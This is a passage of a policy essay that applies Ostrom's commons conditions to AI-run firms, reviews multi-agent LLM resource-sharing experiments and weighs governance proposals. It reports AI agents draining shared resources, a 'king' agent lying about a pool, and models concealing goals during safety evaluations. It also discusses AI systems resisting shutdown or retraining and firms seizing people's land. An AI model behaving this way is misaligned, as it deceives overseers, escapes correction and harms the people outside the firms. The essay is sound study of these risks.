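Settling disputes at low cost keeps quarrels from destroying trust. In Valencia, Spain, farmers' representatives meet every Thursday outside the cathedral and settle irrigation disputes on the spot. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities and newcomers had no effective way to settle their conflict, and in 1999 it led to violence in which four people were shot. AI-run firms should find this condition one of the easiest to meet, since their agents could submit measurements to an agreed arbitrator and get a ruling in seconds. A village downstream would benefit only if the arbitrator also heard complaints from people outside the association.

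Freedom from outside interference means that officials do not overturn the users' rules. Where officials might do so, Ostrom found, a member who loses a vote can appeal to the government, so the group can change a rule only when everyone agrees. AI-run firms would have this freedom by default if people had little leverage over them. But government interference may be the only protection people have against what the firms decide among themselves.

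Nested levels let small groups handle small matters while a larger body handles what they share. Farmers on one ditch, for example, share its water under different rules from those for dividing the river among the main canals. In an economy of AI-run firms, people could govern at the top level. A government could decide how much water all the firms on a river may take, leave them to share it out, and check only the flow past the last factory. If the flow fell too low, it could fine the whole association, giving the firms a reason to police one another. The government would need to know much less than a tax collector does, but it would still need the power to collect the fine.

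### When the users are not the people at risk

In Ostrom's lasting cases, the people who could ruin a resource also lived off it. Törbel, an extreme example, had no resident nobles, few full-time craftsmen and no class of landless workers over seven centuries, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*. Political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, cited by Cox and colleagues, argued in 1992 that having such "mutually vulnerable actors" is the real reason these communities could meet Ostrom's conditions. Other studies have found that villages with closer links to towns and markets tend to cooperate less over irrigation, perhaps because they depend less on the water.

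AI-run firms could be very vulnerable to one another but hardly at all to the loss of breathable air. Suppose chip factories share a valley. Each releases dust, which spoils chips in every factory, and a tonne a year of a gas that harms lungs but not machines. A factory earns 100 a year, minus 8 for every factory in the valley, including itself. Without rules, factories arrive until there are 12, each earning 4, because a thirteenth would lose money.

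Now suppose the factories form an association that meets all of Ostrom's conditions. Every member fits a dust filter that costs 10 a year and cuts the loss from 8 per factory to 2. With *n* factories, their total profit is

*n*(90 − 2*n*)

which is highest at 22 or 23 factories. The association therefore admits 22 and turns the rest away. Dust in the valley falls by more than half, which is good for people's lungs too, but the gas rises from 12 tonnes to 22. The dust had been limiting how many factories the valley could hold, and the firms' cooperation removed that limit. A filter for the gas would cost the firms money and gain them nothing, so they would all vote against it, however much the residents wanted it.

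Ostrom's wording could be read to include the residents, since she wrote that most of those "affected" by the rules should be able to change them. In her cases the people affected were nearly always the users, so the evidence in the table does not show how well a system works when half its voters want something different from the other half, and it might work worse.

In 1992, Ostrom and Edella Schlager distinguished the rights to enter a resource, take from it, manage it, exclude others from it and sell any of these rights. The valley's residents have the first two, since they can breathe the air, but they lack the right to manage it, which they need. Schlager found that inshore fishers with that right were able to organise, and that the right to sell was less essential than economists had claimed. That helps poor residents, because their votes on managing the air could be made unsellable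 to prevent firms from buying them.

### How outsiders have gained a voice

Los Angeles began taking water from the streams that feed Mono Lake, in eastern California, in 1941. The city had permits, but as the lake shrank, birdwatchers and local residents who had no right to the water sued. They got a say because a court could overrule the users. In 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that California had to protect the lake for the public even after issuing the permits. In 1994 the state cut the city's share and set a target level for the lake, though three decades later the water was still well below it.

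The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, gave outsiders votes without involving a court. It sets standards for a label on wood and paper, and its members vote in three groups: businesses, environmental organisations, and social interests such as workers and Indigenous peoples. Each group has a third of the votes however many members it has, so a timber company that made a thousand copies of itself would not increase the business group's share. Studies disagree about how much the label reduces deforestation. Companies join because some buyers want the label, and they would have less reason to join if most wood went to AI-run firms with no preference for it.

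Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, proposes rewriting Ostrom's list to account for outsiders. Stern points out that a fishery has at most a few thousand users, who know they are taking fish and suffer when the fish run out. The climate has billions of users, who damage it as a side effect of driving or heating a house, and much of the harm falls on other continents or later generations. A village can also learn from its mistakes in managing a pasture, because the grass grows back within a few years, whereas carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for at least a thousand years.

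Stern drops the condition of clear boundaries, which makes little sense for the atmosphere, and doubts how far rules can fit local circumstances when the resource is global. The other six conditions still apply, but three change.

| Ostrom's condition | Stern's version |
|---|---|
| Users help to make the rules | All "interested and affected parties" take a meaningful part |
| Monitors answer to the users | Monitors are independent of the users and answer to everyone affected |
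| Governments leave users free to make rules | Governments delegate power and provide knowledge, but may have to stop users from pushing costs onto others |

He adds four conditions. Someone should pay for research on the resource, and some of the money may have to come from outside the group of users. Scientists should work through the evidence with the people affected, because users tend to believe the most optimistic forecast. The rules should change as knowledge improves, and several kinds of institution should share the work.

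Stern also applies the revised list to the risks of new technologies, where the people who profit are often not the ones endangered. This closely describes AI-run firms and the people around them. But his conditions are reasoned proposals, whereas Ostrom drew hers from many successful cases. He notes that global resources offer few such cases to learn from.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the conditions work at larger scales. McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1996) that small and global problems have the same underlying logic, so the lessons should carry over. Cox and colleagues think this plausible for some of the conditions but did not test it. In at least one case, arrangements that had helped users of single groundwater basins in southern California did not work as well when people tried them on a whole region. Pumpers there,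 in San Bernardino County, kept taking too much water.

Stern's list would help people most where someone can make the firms accept it. He suggests that reputation might put some of the necessary pressure on firms without a government, since companies follow costly environmental standards to please customers and investors. That pressure would protect people only while enough of the customers and investors were human.

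### Applying the conditions to AI

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's conditions to companies in which people and AI agents work together. He treats the conditions as ways to stop an agent from serving itself at the company's expense. His mathematical model splits the change in companies' average performance into the effects of competition between companies and competition inside them, and it counts people and AI agents separately. The paper draws an analogy and does not test whether AI agents would keep such rules. Its goal also differs from protecting a shared resource, since a company whose agents all served it faithfully could still poison a river.

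*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats AI as the shared resource and people as its users. It sorts existing projects, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers, by the resource they share and which of Ostrom's eight conditions they address, but it does not measure which projects succeed. It matters here mainly because people who jointly owned computing power or energy would have something that AI-run firms need.

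Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) comes closest to evidence about AI agents themselves. He studied the agents that people run with OpenClaw, a free program, and Moltbook, a social network where more than 770,000 of these agents had accounts, about 12% of them active. He considered Ostrom's approach but chose a checklist from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, because he wanted one that covered every function a society needs. Of 64 such functions, he found at most 19% in place. The developers had built tools for payments, messages and finding other agents, but almost nothing for making or enforcing rules. Other teams' tools for AI agents had the same gaps.

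The score rests on public documents and Ruan's reading of them, and OpenClaw was only a few months old. Its agents also did not depend on a shared resource that they could use up, so they had less reason than herders or fishers to make rules. Experiments that give AI agents such a resource and let them write the rules are a more direct test.

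## Testing how AI agents treat a shared resource

Most researchers who test this use a simulated fishery called GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five AI agents, all running the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts 12 months.

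The five agents can catch 50 tons a month between them indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead of 10, the first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it would have caught over a year at 10 tons a month.

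In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two versions with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river, and most models failed. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while many smaller models used it up in the first month. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's rate to 33.3%. Agents did better when they could talk, and better still when one more sentence was added to their instructions. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) describe that sentence in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* as a warning that stocks would fall the next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

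Many later models can do this arithmetic unprompted, so the 2026 studies mostly ask what happens when the game gets harder.

### Scarcity

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the five agents make binding laws, much as Ostrom's villagers made their own rules. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, software previews its effects, and the agents vote. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round. It can cap catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short.

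Rehm ran eight models, mostly small or mid-sized, five times each. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, everyone avoided starvation in 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5%) and 30 of 40 with them (75%). If laws made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and a standard correction for that raises the figure to 21%, so this is weak evidence that the laws helped.

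When the lake shrank until it could supply only 32.5 units, 5% of runs succeeded with or without laws. At 28 units, 2.5% succeeded with laws and none without. A full lake of that size feeds four agents, so expelling one early enough would have saved the rest. The agents did propose expulsions, but of the 118 bills that named whom to expel, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, and only one of those passed. Firms on an overused river would face the same vote on which of them should close. In the harshest lake, either giving the agents a common fund of 100 units at the start or letting the models reason at greater length raised success to 27.5%.

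In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which AI agents stop restraining their use of a shared resource. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has power to spare by day and too little at night. They share a reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours, which renews itself fastest when half full, and together they need 11 kilowatt-hours from it each night. The agents cannot talk to each other, and each is told to keep its own supply going.

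| Most the reserve can renew in a round | What the agents did over 24 rounds |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | Kept it at least half full |
| 11 kWh | Kept it at least half full, with tiny lapses by one model |
| 10 kWh | Ran it below half by about rounds 8 to 12 |
| 9.17 kWh | Ran it below half by rounds 5 to 7, and emptied it in 29 of 30 runs |

The pattern held for all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3). The agents could have avoided the loss. In the last row, they could have held the reserve at half full by using about 1.8 kilowatt-hours less a night, under 5% of the 40 they used. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players would keep the reserve if they valued each round's electricity at 95% of the previous round's, but drain it if they valued it at 90%. The agents behaved like the less patient players. AI-run firms in a fast-growing economy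 might be even more impatient, for the same reason that Clark's fishery owner would catch every fish if a 30% return were available elsewhere.

### Unequal power and large groups

Agents in these two studies had equal power, but firms rarely do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to that amount. When all four could take at most $30 a round, five of the six models in Borah's main results kept the pool going in every run. Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who still had the $30 limit, or a "king", who could take everything left. In a third version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool, and could lie.

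Across eleven models, survival fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Groups of GPT-5 agents survived every run with a boss and none with a king. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time Borah asked it separately, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left and ended the game in the first round. A firm that draws water downstream of its rivals, with no limit on its intake, is in roughly the king's position.

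In the largest test, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had three small commercial models write strategies as computer code, some under instructions to serve the group and others to be selfish. This let them run groups of up to 256 agents without asking a model for every move. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more.

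On a scale where 0% is the worst outcome and 100% the best, users sharing a resource in groups of four reached 91%. In groups of 64 they reached 15%, and 81% of users ended up with selfish instructions, compared with 44% in the small groups. Scores also fell in larger groups, from 57% to 23%, in a version of the threshold game that Milinski's students played. Two of the three models did well in large groups when every strategy came from the cooperative instructions, so size alone did not cause the collapse. In mixed groups, however, selfish strategies earned more than cooperative ones, and users copied them.

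This result is the one most relevant to the production web, where profitable firms expand and the others close. But the game was very simple. Each strategy could only take a little or a lot, and the agents could not talk or make rules.

### Whether more capable agents do worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents didn't know the limit. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, groups that mixed different models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest groups did. When there was room for more than half, the mixed, learning groups almost never overloaded it.

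The title of Johnson's paper is broader than the experiment supports. "More intelligent" here means more varied and able to learn. The simplest agents each tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so the design had already given them the right answer. The resource also couldn't run out, because every round started afresh. However, Johnson cites a separate check by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones. The other studies had mixed results. Longer reasoning helped Rehm's agents in the harshest lake. In the energy study, it cut Gemini's shortfall by more than three-quarters but had no clear effect on GPT or Grok.

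Groups of agents can also underuse a shared resource. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. The larger server had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the key test, nine jobs were left for the last round, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. Every agent saw a record proving that the larger server worked. In four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose it, so about six jobs finished and the smaller server stood idle. In the fifth model, too many agents chose the smaller server.

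Copies of a model that read the same information tend to do the same thing. Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised completed jobs from 6 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but did little or nothing for two other models. An idle server doesn't harm outsiders, but if one model ran a thousand firms and they all read that a river had recovered, they might all start drawing water from it in the same week.

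Stronger models have also struggled when each agent works for a different person. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), teams of agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent acting for everybody achieved 64%. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they were given a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value. This supports giving someone authority over a shared budget, and counts somewhat against leaving the users to sort it out.

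### What the tests leave out

In the fishery, the reserve and the pool, agents that took too much ruined their own future. The same is true of GovSim's river, where the agents own factories but need clean water from the river they pollute. Good results in such games show that AI agents can look after their own interests. The valley of chip factories was a different problem, because the association there controlled the dust that spoiled its chips but let the lung-damaging gas increase.

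*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates a learning program that can reach its goal by a fast route that pollutes, a slower route, or a detour that removes pollution. The pollution harms only someone else. The program nearly always took the polluting route until the researchers paid it to clean up. But the test used a single simple program whose only goal was speed, which nearly guaranteed this result. Language models learn from human writing and might take the harm to others into account without being paid.

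The votes in Rehm's study give a little evidence on that. The agents expressed ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, but telling them that an expelled agent would not survive cut support for expelling it by only 10 percentage points. Requiring a documented violation and a prior warning cut support by 28 points.

Instructions had a much larger effect. In the harshest lake, 34% of agents voted for a law that would remove them. That share rose to 91% when the instructions included a note about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when they included a note to act in their own interest. An AI-run firm would get its instructions from its owner, so tests that use a researcher's neutral wording may not predict its behaviour well.

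Agents may also be following a familiar story. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulated commons whose design meant that one agent's withdrawals never affected another's results. The agents still acted according to the situation described to them. A model that has read a lot about overfishing could therefore behave well in a fishery game but badly in a business that has nothing to do with fishing.

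Most groups had four to seven members, and many tests ran each model only five times per condition. A group that survives all five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%.

### A better test

A better test would put the agents in charge of firms and make the resource matter only to people outside them. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. In it, eight AI-run companies each begin with $500,000 and compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying stock and investing. To measure one AI system's effect on the other firms, the researchers replace it with a simple rule-based manager and run the market again. GPT-5.6 Sol earned its own firm about $132,000 more than the simple manager did, but left the eight firms together about $90,000 worse off. The test doesn't include harm to anyone except rival firms.

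Suppose a river runs past the eight factories to a town. Each firm can use a cheap process that releases 20 tonnes of waste a year or a clean one that releases 10 and costs $30,000 more. The river can safely take 80 tonnes, so all eight must use the clean process. Every 10 tonnes above 80 does $80,000 of damage a year.

In one version, each firm's pollution does $10,000 of damage to the machines of each of the eight firms. A firm that switches to the clean process alone spends $30,000 and saves itself $10,000, but if all eight switch, each spends $30,000 and saves $80,000. This is an ordinary commons, like those Ostrom studied. In the other version, the $80,000 of damage from each polluting firm falls on the town, and the firms lose nothing. The total harm is the same in both versions, and in both the firms can talk and pass binding rules, so any difference in the river's condition would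 come from who bears the harm.

The researchers would then repeat both versions with 64 and 512 firms, enlarging the river in proportion to keep the limit at 10 tonnes per firm. Otherwise, a failure could be due to either the larger number of firms or the smaller share of river for each. Profitable firms should be able to copy themselves, and bankrupt ones should close. The agents' instructions should range from "maximise profit" to "run the business responsibly". Some runs should change who bears the damage in the accounts without changing the story the agents read, to detect agents that respond to the story rather than the accounts.

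This would take a lot of computing. Yan and colleagues' 53 runs used more than eight billion tokens, about 156 million each, and at that rate a single run with 512 firms would need about ten billion. Having the agents write their policies as code and revise them once a year, an approach similar to that of Willis and colleagues, would use far fewer tokens.

The strongest evidence for relying on self-governance would be that the agents keep the river safe when pollution harms only the town, at every group size, when their instructions are simply to make money, and after a polluting newcomer has started taking their customers. It would take about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If the agents keep the river safe only when their instructions mention responsibility, the town's safety depends on whoever writes those instructions, and someone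 would have to make the firms' owners write good ones.

If the firms protect the river when ruining it would damage their machines, but ruin it when doing so would harm only the town, that would count heavily against relying on them. If they ruin it in both cases, they cannot be trusted to protect even a resource they need themselves. If the river survives with eight firms but not with 512, that would suggest self-governance might work for one small valley but probably not for the atmosphere.

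We would learn more from a failure than from a success, because models may behave better when they recognise a test, and a simulated firm never faces decades of pressure from real competitors. Either result would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the test whenever firms adopted new ones.

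## Making the rules hold when people have little leverage

If tests showed that AI-run firms would ruin a river whenever only the town suffered, someone would have to stop them. Taxes, permits, treaties and lawsuits all ultimately depend on people's force or wealth, so they would fail in the last stage of Critch's story, when people have too little of either. Governments could prepare substitutes while they still have leverage, but each substitute would need someone to uphold it once people could not.

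### Passing rules early

*Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Cloud companies, which run AI models for the developers, would count the tokens and report the tax owed. An early tax would face less lobbying because firms that might later oppose it do not exist yet.

But the paper considers only an economy in which people still do most of the consuming. It leaves out a later stage, in which AI systems both produce and consume, because only the most extreme forecasts include it. The production web is close to that stage, and cloud companies would be poor tax collectors if AI-run firms owned them.

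Whoever holds power later can repeal a rule. Lawmakers can make repeal harder by writing the rule into a constitution. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the latest amendment took effect in 1992. But the rule still works only if officials and judges obey it, and they might find ways around it if AI-run firms paid most of the taxes that fund their salaries.

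Equipment can outlast the rule that required it. A clean furnace that is expensive to install but cheap to run will probably keep running after the rule is repealed. Three years after a repeal, only about one plant in six will be new if plants last 30 years and industry grows by 2.3% a year. If industry doubles every year, seven in eight will be new, and the rule won't have applied to them. Early laws are therefore most useful when they shape something that lasts, such as who controls computing power or how developers train the AI systems that run firms.

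### Owning part of the economy

People could own shares in AI-run firms, either directly or through a public fund. Even if the shares grew in value as fast as the economy grew, they would last only as long as property law does, because a share is an entry in a register that a firm could ignore without taking anything from anyone by force.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that a government sharing out wealth can later withhold it. They suggest also giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold labour.

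If citizens held the keys to 30% of the world's computing power, they could switch it off until firms stopped poisoning a river. The locks on the chips would enforce this right without a court. But if firms built new chips without locks and doubled total computing power every year, the citizens' share would fall to 15% after one year and below 4% after three. To prevent this, the law would have to cover every new chip, which is possible only while people control the chip factories.

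This kind of strike also has the waiting problem, because each citizen earns more by leasing while the others strike. The locks could solve it by opening only while a trusted gauge showed clean water, but whenever they closed, everyone else who relied on those chips would lose the use of them too.

### Building AI systems that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and obey the law only when doing so benefits them. A henchman running a steelworks would buy permits only while inspectors were likely to catch it cheating, whereas a law-following agent would keep buying them even if the inspectors lost their power.

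Agents will not follow the law by default. Current training methods cannot guarantee that an AI system does what its developers intend, and a system that did what its owner wanted would break the law if its owner wanted it to. Penalties after the event are weak when firms can hide what they did or cannot pay. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require people in some high-stakes settings to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. They are most confident about this requirement for government agents and undecided about private firms. A test could miss a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models concealed their goals during safety evaluations.

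Two other ideas from O'Keefe and colleagues would need little policing once in place. Governments' AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate of law-following, and chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents. If private firms' agents also refused to deal with uncertified ones, a steelworks run by an uncertified agent would struggle to buy ore. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, except that software would enforce it instead of customs officers. It too would need most of the market to take part.

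Law-following agents would uphold whatever law was in force. They could legally lobby a legislature to raise the cap on waste dumped into a river, and they would obey the new cap if it passed. They could also buy up farmland for solar panels, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, unless a law protected the land.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should interpret the law. It might predict how a court would rule, assuming no one bribes the judge or hides evidence, but this works only if firms do not control the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggest sending such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

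### Firms that want people to survive

Developers could also build AI systems that value human survival for its own sake, so that an AI-run firm would count a ruined river as a loss. The effect would depend heavily on how much the systems valued it. In the earlier example of 100 producers, a unit of restraint cost 10. If the 95 AI-run firms valued habitability as much as the other five producers do, an agreement would become worthwhile, but each firm would still wait for the others to act.

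People's gain in that example was 1,000 a unit. A firm that counted people's gains more than 1% as heavily as its own would restrain itself even if nobody else did.

Competition might weed out such firms. Some readers of Critch's essay doubt this, arguing that an automated firm that served its owners well could bargain, build and invest as fast as any other, and would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. Critch replies that restraint costs money. A board that makes its AI chief executive check in before hard decisions falls behind one that does not, so boards drop the checks, even though each wishes the others had kept them.

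Much of this depends on how much restraint costs. Suppose two firms start out equal. The careless one reinvests all its profits, and the careful one spends some on restraint and reinvests the rest.

| Share of profits spent on restraint | Years until the careful firm is half its rival's size, if the rival doubles every year | The same, if the rival grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 152 |
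| 10% | 14 | 76 |
| 30% | 4 | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | 15 |

If restraint costs 5%, the careful firm can keep up for a long time, which supports the objection. If it costs 30%, careful firms would soon be a small part of a fast-growing economy. A firm can also postpone some costs by reinvesting everything now and paying its owners later, so it loses nothing by planning to be generous, but it cannot count on restoring a climate it has ruined.

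Even when restraint is cheap, careless firms can do enormous damage while they remain a minority. If they make up 1% of an economy that doubles every year and never gain any ground, they will be as large as today's whole economy after

ln(100) / ln(2) ≈ 6.6 years

A cap that binds every firm removes the disadvantage of being careful, because all firms then pay the same for each tonne they release. The objection is then right, and a firm that serves its owners well can compete with any other. Without such a cap, Critch's reply is right about any harm that is expensive to avoid, and a careless minority can do lasting damage even when the harm is cheap to avoid. Careful firms could enforce a cap themselves by refusing to sell to careless ones, but only if they controlled most of what those firms needed.

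People who raise the objection also expect honest AI advisers to warn governments while a handful of major powers can still impose limits on everyone. That would be the best time to act, though the shipping talks show that knowing about a danger does not guarantee a deal.

### AI inspectors and police

O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will need trusted AI systems to oversee the others, because unaided people won't be able to judge what very capable systems are doing. AI systems with robots could also close plants if human police no longer could, but enforcement would then depend on whom those systems obeyed.

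If the machines enforcing the rules obeyed the government, a minister who needed the polluting plants' taxes to pay pensions could call off enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a worse danger, that loyal machines would carry out an aspiring dictator's orders when people might refuse. If the enforcers instead followed a rule that nobody could change, nobody could correct a faulty gauge or tighten a limit that proved too loose.

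One compromise would be to give ten countries or institutions one key each and require nine keys to loosen a limit but only four to tighten it. Any two holders could then block a looser limit, but firms that had won over seven holders could still block a tighter one.

The enforcers would also need electricity, spare parts and software updates. AI-run firms that supplied these could disable the enforcers without any keys. Enforcers that made their own supplies would be safer from the firms but harder for people to control, since machines that can close a defended plant can probably overpower a town.

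In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much power people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang responded by warning against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

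Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguishes machines governing people from machines doing more of their work. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also accused rival executives of offering slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

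AI enforcers would make it harder to tell governing from doing a job. An AI that closes a plant for breaking a cap people voted for is doing a job, but if people cannot stop it, it is also governing.

### Giving AI systems a stake in the courts

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI-run firm already has these rights as a company, but the AI system running it does not. Salib and Goldstein argue that a developer will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's, and that the system will want to resist. Each side then does best by trying to defeat the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects the developer to shut it down.

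Courts can enforce small trades between people and AI systems, and each trade leaves both sides better off. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein argue that the prospect of many such trades would make peace worth more than victory. A pact not to destroy each other would not help, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Courts could also hold AI systems with property to legal duties, because those systems would have something to lose.

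How long peace lasts depends on what people have to sell. Suppose trade with people is worth 5 a year to an AI-run firm, and seizing their land and water would be worth 100 once. If the firm can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the trade is worth 5 / 0.04 = 125, and the firm keeps the peace. If it can earn 30%, the trade is worth only about 17, and the firm gains more by seizing the land and water. At that rate, trade would have to grow by more than 25% a year for peace to be worth more to the firm.

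Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something worth buying for longer than many think, because AI systems may be so productive at other tasks that it makes sense to leave some work to people. That may well be true for a time, but it is doubtful when people have little leverage because they have little to offer.

An AI-run firm could trade peacefully with people in one region while poisoning a river in another. The residents there could sue, but firms might ignore the ruling and settle disputes among themselves through their own arbitrators. They would have more reason to defend people's rights in court if their own contracts depended on the same courts.

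Hendrycks and colleagues would put off any decision on AI rights. A developer can copy an AI agent in seconds, so agents with property and votes could soon outnumber people, and their rights would be hard to take back. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose do not include voting, but copies that owned property could still buy up land. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead tie each agent to a legal entity with human oversight, and have agents refuse to trade with any agent that lacked such an entity.

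For now, requiring a human owner seems the safer choice, because lawmakers can grant rights later but would struggle to take them back. But AI systems that the law treats only as property have little reason of their own to keep the courts working.
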